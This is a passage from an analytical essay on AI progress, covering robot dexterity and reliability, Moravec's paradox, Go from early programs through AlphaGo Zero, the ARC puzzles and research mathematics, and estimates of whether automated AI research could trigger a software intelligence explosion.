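| Physical Intelligence | Holson's household challenges | 52% on average | Not given | None shown |

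The last row refers to 15 chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. He expected it to take years before robots could do them. Physical Intelligence did 11 of them within months according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, or 10 according to Understanding AI. The company trained its general model further on each chore, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robot washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

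A success rate of 52% is well short of even one nine of reliability (90%). The missing trial counts also matter, because a robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts could easily have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. DYNA's figure is firmer, since it means about five failures in 850 attempts, but it comes from handling napkins, which vary little. The largest comparison in Rivière and Denain's survey comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. On nearly every task, its broadly trained model matched or beat robots trained for that task alone.

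Robots are also getting better at working in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that could tidy rooms in homes it had never seen, though the company called it "far from perfect". It had trained on data from around 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that folded laundry even though the company had no data of that robot folding anything. Generalist's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt an action with the objects in new positions after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. In another test, researchers taught it to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and it still swept them up when they replaced the brush with a banana.

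When Rivière and Denain published their survey in February 2026, robots still could not do many ordinary jobs. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. In the best attempt at assembling furniture, a robot held planks in place while a person drove the screws. The main exception was picking items in warehouses, where reliability was above 99% because companies can design a warehouse around its robots. In July, Google DeepMind released a model that controlled a humanoid's whole body, but Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) that dexterity still lagged. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. Outside a few controlled settings, robot hands are still stalled, although they have improved much faster since 2023 than before.

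### Whether the paradox is true

Narayanan says nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and look for a pattern. He thinks researchers notice only the tasks that interest them. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses it. Predicting hit songs is hard for both, so few serious researchers work on it. Leaving out both kinds of task leaves only those that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox appear true. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the milder criticism that how hard a task is for people does not match well with how hard it is for machines.

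These objections are convincing against the paradox as a general law. They are less convincing against Erdil, who uses the evolutionary history of particular tasks and the available data to predict the order in which AI will master them. That order has held so far, since AI has advanced much further in programming than in plumbing. But this is only modest support for Erdil's theory, especially when other theories predict the same order.

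Narayanan also doubts that machines could master abstract reasoning separately from other skills. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well when someone could state all the rules but failed in areas like law and medicine, where reasoning takes common sense. If human reasoning depends on what animals learned over hundreds of millions of years, a machine that lacks that learning should reason badly. Language models are some evidence against this view, since they have acquired a fair amount of common sense from text and images without having a body.

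Computer vision is a bigger problem for the evolutionary explanation. Evolutionary age may help explain why machines could play chess before they could see, but it can't explain why handling objects came last. Researchers used to cite vision alongside robotics as an example of the paradox, until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Narayanan points out that the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s but needed suitable chips. Eyes are much older than hands and were under strong selection pressure, yet machines learned to recognize objects before they could handle them. Moving around is also older than fine handwork, but Rivière and Denain found navigation to be the most mature robotic skill. They attribute this to tolerance for error, since a robot can be 10 centimeters off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

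### Data, money and compute

A shortage of data explains more. The web is full of text and pictures, but it has very little about how hard to press a sponge. Physical Intelligence notes that nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody could put it into words. To test how much prior experience with robots mattered, the company gave an ordinary vision and language model the extra training for Holson's chores, but not the broad robot training its own model had received. It completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the company's model.

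Generalist's results seem to support the same explanation. Its average success on simple tasks rose from 64% to 99% between one model and the next as its data grew past 500,000 hours, though the new model may have differed in other ways. But 500,000 hours is a lot of data by human standards. A thirty-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours and can fold a shirt and cook dinner. The comparison is loose, because much of Generalist's data shows people at work, and watching may teach less than practice. It still suggests that Erdil is right that brains learn physical skills far more efficiently than current models do.

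Robotics has also had less money and fewer people, which *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* (The Atlantic, 2023) gave as part of the reason it had fallen behind. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the compute used for leading models in other fields. It concluded that compute was not the obstacle, presumably because developers could have bought more if they thought it would help. Robot models can also be small. π0.7 builds on an open Google model with four billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The Substack writer ameliakmichael observes that such models already parse instructions and recognize objects well enough, so advances in chatbots seldom improve robots.

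These causes have different implications for AI research. If robots lag because evolution gave people excellent hands, AI research should be easier to automate, since evolution never selected people for it. If they lag because robotics lacks money and compute, AI research should be little affected, because AI companies spend heavily on both. A shortage of data could slow some parts of AI research more than others, since code is abundant but there are few written records of the research judgment that Reed describes. A laboratory can produce more examples by running experiments and recording the results, without sending people into a hundred homes to collect data with grippers.

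### AI as a robotics engineer

Robotics could also speed up if AI that is good at software did the engineers' work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of how much Claude would help. Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect after reading bad advice online, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at some things, including writing its control program. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself, and two teams are too few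 to measure precisely how much Claude helped.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran a follow-up, reported in *Project Fetch*, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills. Claude still couldn't fetch the ball, which people using a handheld controller had managed with practice. It positioned the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

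*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills, mostly in simulation. When language models moved a robot arm directly in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. Controlling a legged robot in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. Models did much better when they could supervise a network already trained to control the arm, though on familiar tasks every model did worse than that network alone. On three new tasks that the network always failed, the strongest models succeeded in some attempts.

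Berman and colleagues also had the models train controllers for legged robots, which is robotics research on a small scale. Each model had a GPU and four hours. It chose the training environment and network design, and wrote the reward function. This is the formula that scores a robot's behavior so it can learn by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trained the best controllers, and newer Claude models generally beat older ones. In 2025 Anthropic had found that Claude couldn't yet do a similar job on its own. But none of the models got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

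These experiments show that AI can greatly speed up the software side of robotics. How much that speeds up the whole field depends on what else engineers spend their time on. If programming takes half of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster. Physical Intelligence reports that most of its work on Holson's chores was collecting data, which Claude's programming would have done little to shorten.

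Better instructions can sometimes replace more data. In an early test with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. A researcher then spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task, and the success rate rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. Language models are good at rewriting explanations, so they may help robots more as robots get better at following instructions.

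### Skills that need no body

AI research shares few of the difficulties that have held back robot hands. A researcher doesn't have to correct their balance dozens of times a second or judge how firmly to hold an egg, and failed experiments don't break physical objects. AI has also become very good at some intellectual work while robots remain clumsy. Anthropic reports that Claude spent 11 days writing a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own. Such work evidently doesn't require physical skill, so slow progress in robotics is weak evidence that AI research will be slow to automate.

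Skills that don't need a body can also be hard for AI. Narayanan suggests that AI reasoning improves quickly where something can check the answers. A chess program learns at once whether it won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly. Medical reasoning also can't get far ahead of what medicine has discovered.

AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, and a small training run can often show within hours whether a change to a model improves its scores. Erdil may therefore be right to put research early in his order of automation, even though he doubts, for other reasons, that software alone could drive an explosion. But a laboratory may need months to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. AI gets few chances to practice this judgment, so its progress there could be as slow as it has been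 with laundry.

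## Go, mathematics and puzzle tests, where slow progress ended quickly

Go is the usual example of a stall that ended suddenly. Programs played it badly for almost forty years and stayed at amateur level for most of another decade. Then, in under three years, they went from losing to strong amateurs to beating the top-ranked player in the world. Progress on abstract puzzles and research mathematics has since followed much the same pattern. If stalls generally end like this, the long delays in driving and robotics are weak evidence of how soon or how fast either will improve.

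### Go before AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance. They were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest, and better than the best players in 2017.

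Go players measure strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. The ranks run from 30 kyu (a beginner) up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with professionals mostly above that. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, took an 11-stone handicap against each of three trainee professionals from Taiwan and won two of the three games. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts that performance at about 6 kyu, a rank many hobbyists reach.

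Chess programs of the time looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* explains why this failed in Go. A player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess, and no simple count shows who is ahead. The best scoring rules were about as accurate as a beginner's judgment. Extra processing power also had little effect on how well programs played from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info.

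Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, got around the need for a scoring rule. The program plays a position out to the end many times, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how often each side wins. As it does so, it builds up a tree of possible moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. In a common version, it explores whichever move has the highest value of

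*W*/*N* + *C* √(ln *T* / *N*)

where *N* is how often the program has tried the move, *W* is how many of those games it won, *T* is the number of games it has tried from that position and *C* is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that the program has hardly tried. More playouts give better estimates, so faster computers became useful again. Within about five years the best programs had risen from weak kyu ranks to strong amateur dan.

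### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to the tree search. One network learned from human experts' games to suggest moves, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

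AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with two steps. A single network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of the winner, *v*. A tree search then uses the network to look ahead, which gives better move probabilities, *π*. When the game ends, training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce

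(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second pulls the network's first guesses toward the moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages needlessly large parameters. A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network something better to copy.

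The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to do the same. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A larger version trained for 40 days, and the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts its rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, a gap that size means a top professional would win about one game in 5,600.

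### A jump or a steeper trend

Before AlphaGo, Go programs improved fairly steadily. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected several sets of ratings and found that they rose by about one stone a year. Progress was uneven over shorter periods. In one series of challenge matches, programs improved by four stones in one year and not at all over another three years.

Extending that trend gives roughly the right date for AlphaGo's success. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone, given a four-stone handicap, beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional of the highest rank. Computer-go.info treats such a professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur and counts a four-stone handicap as a gap of 3.5 dan, so Crazy Stone was playing at about 5.5 dan. At one stone a year, a program would have reached 9 dan around late 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in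 2011, predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was further off when he told *Wired* that it might take another decade.

But progress between those two points was uneven. Crazy Stone lost a match to a 6-dan amateur in 2014, so programs had gained little since the year before. AlphaGo then gained at least three and a half stones in about a year and a half, more than twice the usual rate.

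Elo ratings from games between programs show a much larger break. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The ratings come from Silver and colleagues, except for Crazy Stone's, which is read from the chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

| Program | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Beat Ishida with four stones, 2013 | About 1,900 |
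| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, October 2017 | 5,185 |

Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Processors doubled in power about every two years, and she thought hardware and better methods contributed about equally. These figures imply progress of roughly 100 points a year. At that rate, the first AlphaGo was about 12 years ahead of Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo Zero was 33 years ahead.

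Hardware explains some of the gap, since AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. But for hardware to explain all of it, AlphaGo would have needed over 5,000 times Crazy Stone's computing power. Better design mattered more over time. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the version that beat Lee used 48. When Silver and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

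The two measures disagree partly because they are based on games against different opponents. A small advantage probably decides more games between strong players than between weak ones, so a handicap stone may be worth many more rating points near the top than lower down. Both measures suggest that progress sped up from around 2015, but only the ratings from games between programs suggest a jump. Someone who followed programs' results against people could have forecast Lee's defeat to within about a year.

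The funding behind Go programs changed as well as the methods. In 2013 Grace noted that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, whereas DeepMind had the staff and chips of a corporate laboratory. This fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people have been trying. But it doesn't explain the last 1,400 rating points, which DeepMind added in the year and a half after Lee's defeat, when large companies were already competing.

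### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from different companies, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had produced a stronger player by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. The program was also simple, and one laboratory had built it without buying parts from a wide market. Above all, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, without any AI improving itself in the sense Good had imagined.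 If ordinary research could produce gains that fast, Yudkowsky saw less reason to expect slow gains from AI that did improve itself. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had "lost money betting against the speed" of AlphaGo's progress.

He also granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself, but replied that people have the same rules and board and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Anyone who thinks the real world will slow AI down must therefore believe that it contains facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close to this, and the miles Waymo had to drive to show that its cars were safe are some evidence for it.

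Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and each far outperforms people at something. He said most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no sign that the next tool would be the last one needed. He thought progress, averaged over all the tasks in an economy, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. One reader suggested that long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would count against his view, and Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence to look for.

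Since then, developers have used broadly the same kind of network and training to make models that write software, prove theorems and solve puzzles. This is much of what Hanson said would count against his view. His doubts that a single project would get far ahead of the others have held up better. By the end of 2017, other companies had Go programs that could beat professionals. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, eight days after Anthropic's had set the record.

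### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether AI could work out something new instead of recalling what it had seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

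The scores below come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). The November 2026 scores come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
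| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

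Progress was slow for years only on the first test. Language models gained five percentage points in four years, then about 70 within a year. The main change was that OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before it replied, using trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Scores on the two later tests rose from near zero to their latest levels in about 18 months and eight months, but neither rise followed a stall. The tests' designers chose puzzles that people could solve and models at the time could not, so the first scores were bound to be low. That choice mostly explains why o3 scored 76% on the first test and 3% on the second, but the drop also shows that o3's skill at the first set of puzzles was narrower than 76% suggested.

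The 100% and 70.3% scores were measured with different software. To play a game, a language model needs software that describes the screen to it, passes on its moves and determines what it can keep in memory. The standard setup gives every model the same software, so differences in score come from the models. ARC Prize verified the perfect run on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so that score reflects both the model and the adaptation, and isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.2, which scored higher on the standard setup. The perfect run does show that Astra could solve every game when the software suited it, which matters to anyone asking what a company could get out of its own model. But the last 30 points came from people's engineering, and a new kind of task might need that work again.

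### Research mathematics

Computers have been proving theorems since 1956, when a program called Logic Theorist proved some from *Principia Mathematica*. Forty years later another program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. Such successes were rare, and progress stayed slow for almost seventy years, because most research problems were far beyond what any program could do without a person directing it.

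FrontierMath gives the clearest measure of how quickly slow progress in mathematics ended. Epoch AI released this set of very hard problems, with answers that a computer can check, in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI and found that specialists had done better than the public or practiced forecasters, but had still expected too little progress.

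AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Companies can prepare their models for a benchmark, at least for the style of its questions, but that can't explain these results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

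The Jacobian conjecture fell in between. It concerns functions made of polynomials that take several numbers and return just as many. It says that if a determinant measuring how the function stretches space is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the function. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. A computer can check a counterexample in moments by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The model therefore had to search well, but it could confirm a success at once.

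The slow period probably ended because of much more computing power and the same training in long reasoning that raised the ARC scores. The companies have published too little about their methods to show how much each contributed. Some famous problems, including whether P equals NP, were still unsolved in early December 2026.

### How often progress jumps

Three well-known cases can't show how common sudden progress is, since people remember them because they were sudden. AI Impacts tried to measure this more systematically by extending past trends and calculating how many years of progress at the old rate a single event produced. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 37 technological trends, ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress, and another five produced between ten and a hundred years. The largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons,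 which were about 4,500 times as effective as the same weight of TNT. A thousand years of work on chemical explosives had improved their effectiveness by a factor of about four.

Such jumps are rarer than those numbers suggest. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress in 20 of 38 trends, but the researchers mostly chose cases that already looked discontinuous. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. If their growth was already accelerating toward a limit, as warship data suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

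Some jumps come from steady progress that a measure fails to register. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two pilots flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but the record didn't reflect this until one could fly far enough. Tests that record only wins hide progress in the same way. A Go program that improves by a stone a year loses every even game against a champion until it fairly suddenly starts winning. Similarly, a car that becomes steadily more reliable still needs a driver until it is reliable enough to drive itself.

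Chess, in contrast to Go, shows that a milestone can seem abrupt even when the progress behind it is smooth. IBM's Deep Blue caused a sensation when it beat the world champion in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in ratings equal to ten or more years of progress. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year for decades.

AI Impacts also estimated how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at English draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts (2020) found that recognizing objects in the ImageNet collection of photographs took only three years, but that was from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. These times depend heavily on the starting point. Go took over 30 years from beginner to champion, but only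 about eight from the lowest dan ranks.

### What cars and robots lack

In all three domains, an attempt takes only computing time and nothing physical has to move. A computer can also check most results, by scoring a finished game, comparing a grid with the right answer or following a formal proof line by line. Computers can check less of research mathematics. Experts had to read the proof about unit distances. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners called solving problems a proxy for the subject's real aim, understanding, and no computer can score understanding.

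Go met all of these conditions in 1968, but progress was still slow for decades. Easy practice evidently isn't enough to end a stall if nobody has a method that can learn from it. Once DeepMind had such a method, easy practice let its program go from random moves to superhuman play in days. So the absence of physical trials helps explain why the slow period ended quickly, but not why it ended when it did.

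A robot could not match that speed even with an equally good method. The napkin-folding robot in the previous section made about 850 attempts in a day. At that rate, one robot would need 16 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. A thousand robots could do it in about six days, so the obstacle is partly the money to buy them, but someone would also have to reset the napkins and judge the folding.

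ImageNet suggests another way for a stall to end. Programs that recognize objects learn from photographs that people have taken and labeled, rather than by practicing against themselves. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. That October, Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, when everyone else had about 25%, according to an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that Grace quotes. The photographs had taken years of human effort, but that work was finished before the new method arrived. If robot companies build up a similar stock of recorded movements, or find a method that needs much less data, robot hands could improve as abruptly.

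Silver and Hassabis cautiously suggested that AlphaGo Zero's methods might next work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. They did not mention driving or housework. Driving requires physical trials, and even after its stall ended, Waymo took six years to expand from its first city to 15.

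## The reply that software alone could drive an explosion

Attempts at Go, puzzles and mathematics require only computing time, and the same might be true of AI research if AI could improve its own software on chips that companies already own. Whether this would cause an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Each software improvement provides more and better AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make.

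### From automated researchers to a loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from AI that can do everything AI researchers and engineers do, from choosing questions to running experiments. To keep hardware out of the argument, they assume that the stock of chips stops growing at that moment. The loop then works as follows:

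1. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training can therefore use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected this to become millions within a few years.
2. Many of those copies work on AI software, which improves faster than it did under human researchers. Software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, and they guess that this would fall to a month or two.
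3. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce makes the next improvement, and so on.

The feedback loop can run quickly because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

A large number of copies may do the work of far fewer people. Eth and Davidson allow that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the thinking time needed to fall soon afterwards. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects the first AI that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. He bases this on Moravec's paradox. Computers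 are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as researching a question on the web. Their advantage shrinks as AI takes on work that suits the human brain.

Even on that assumption, the AI workforce would be large. By Erdil's figures, all of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024 could together do about as many operations per second as four million human brains. A company with a twentieth of them could run the equivalent of 200,000 people, far more than any AI laboratory employs.

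### The condition for an explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two opposing effects with imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month. They start with one AI, whose first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling in efficiency doubles the workforce again. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over one, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Software can't improve without limit, so the pattern would have to break before then.

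The general version uses a single number, *r*, for the returns to software R&D. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. (A gain in capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would.) If *S* is the level of software and *E* is all the effort so far, then *S* is proportional to *E*<sup>*r*</sup>. For *S* to double, *E* must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also gives the laboratory twice as many researchers. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workforce gives the time:

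time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

If *r* is one, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is greater than one, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows the effect for several values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

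| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% more | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37% less | 2.7 months |

Progress can still be rapid for a while if *r* is below one. At 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems already improve by very roughly this much each year, counting better chips and higher spending as well as better software. But these gains would come when AI could already do all of AI research.

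### Estimates of *r*

The same ratio can be estimated for human researchers, which is useful because nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory. If the number of people in a field doubled while the efficiency of its software doubled twice, *r* was about two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several such estimates and adds one based mainly on how much the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen. The table combines these with the estimates that Eth and Davidson report.

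| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tadepalli |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
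| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Solving logic formulas | 3.5 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |

Most central estimates are above one, but most ranges extend below it, and the data are poor. Counting researchers misses both changes in their ability and ideas borrowed from neighboring fields. Most estimates concern the cost of training a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running one. Tadepalli corrects for this, but his sources for the pace of efficiency gains disagree by a factor of ten. He also has to compare staff growth since late 2022 with efficiency gains between April 2024 and November 2025.

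Converting these numbers into an *r* for automated research takes further guesswork. Davidson and Thomas Houlden attempt it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin with 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding methods for new scales of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5, leaving 1.2, because people will already have made the easy discoveries by then. The result is close to the starting point only because the upward adjustments, which multiply *r* by almost three, happen to roughly cancel the downward ones, which divide it by more than three. A modest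 error in either would put the result clearly above or below the threshold.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden use this estimate in a model of what happens after full automation. They suppose that a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases research labor 900-fold. Software progress speeds up much less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. From surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic calculation, they estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

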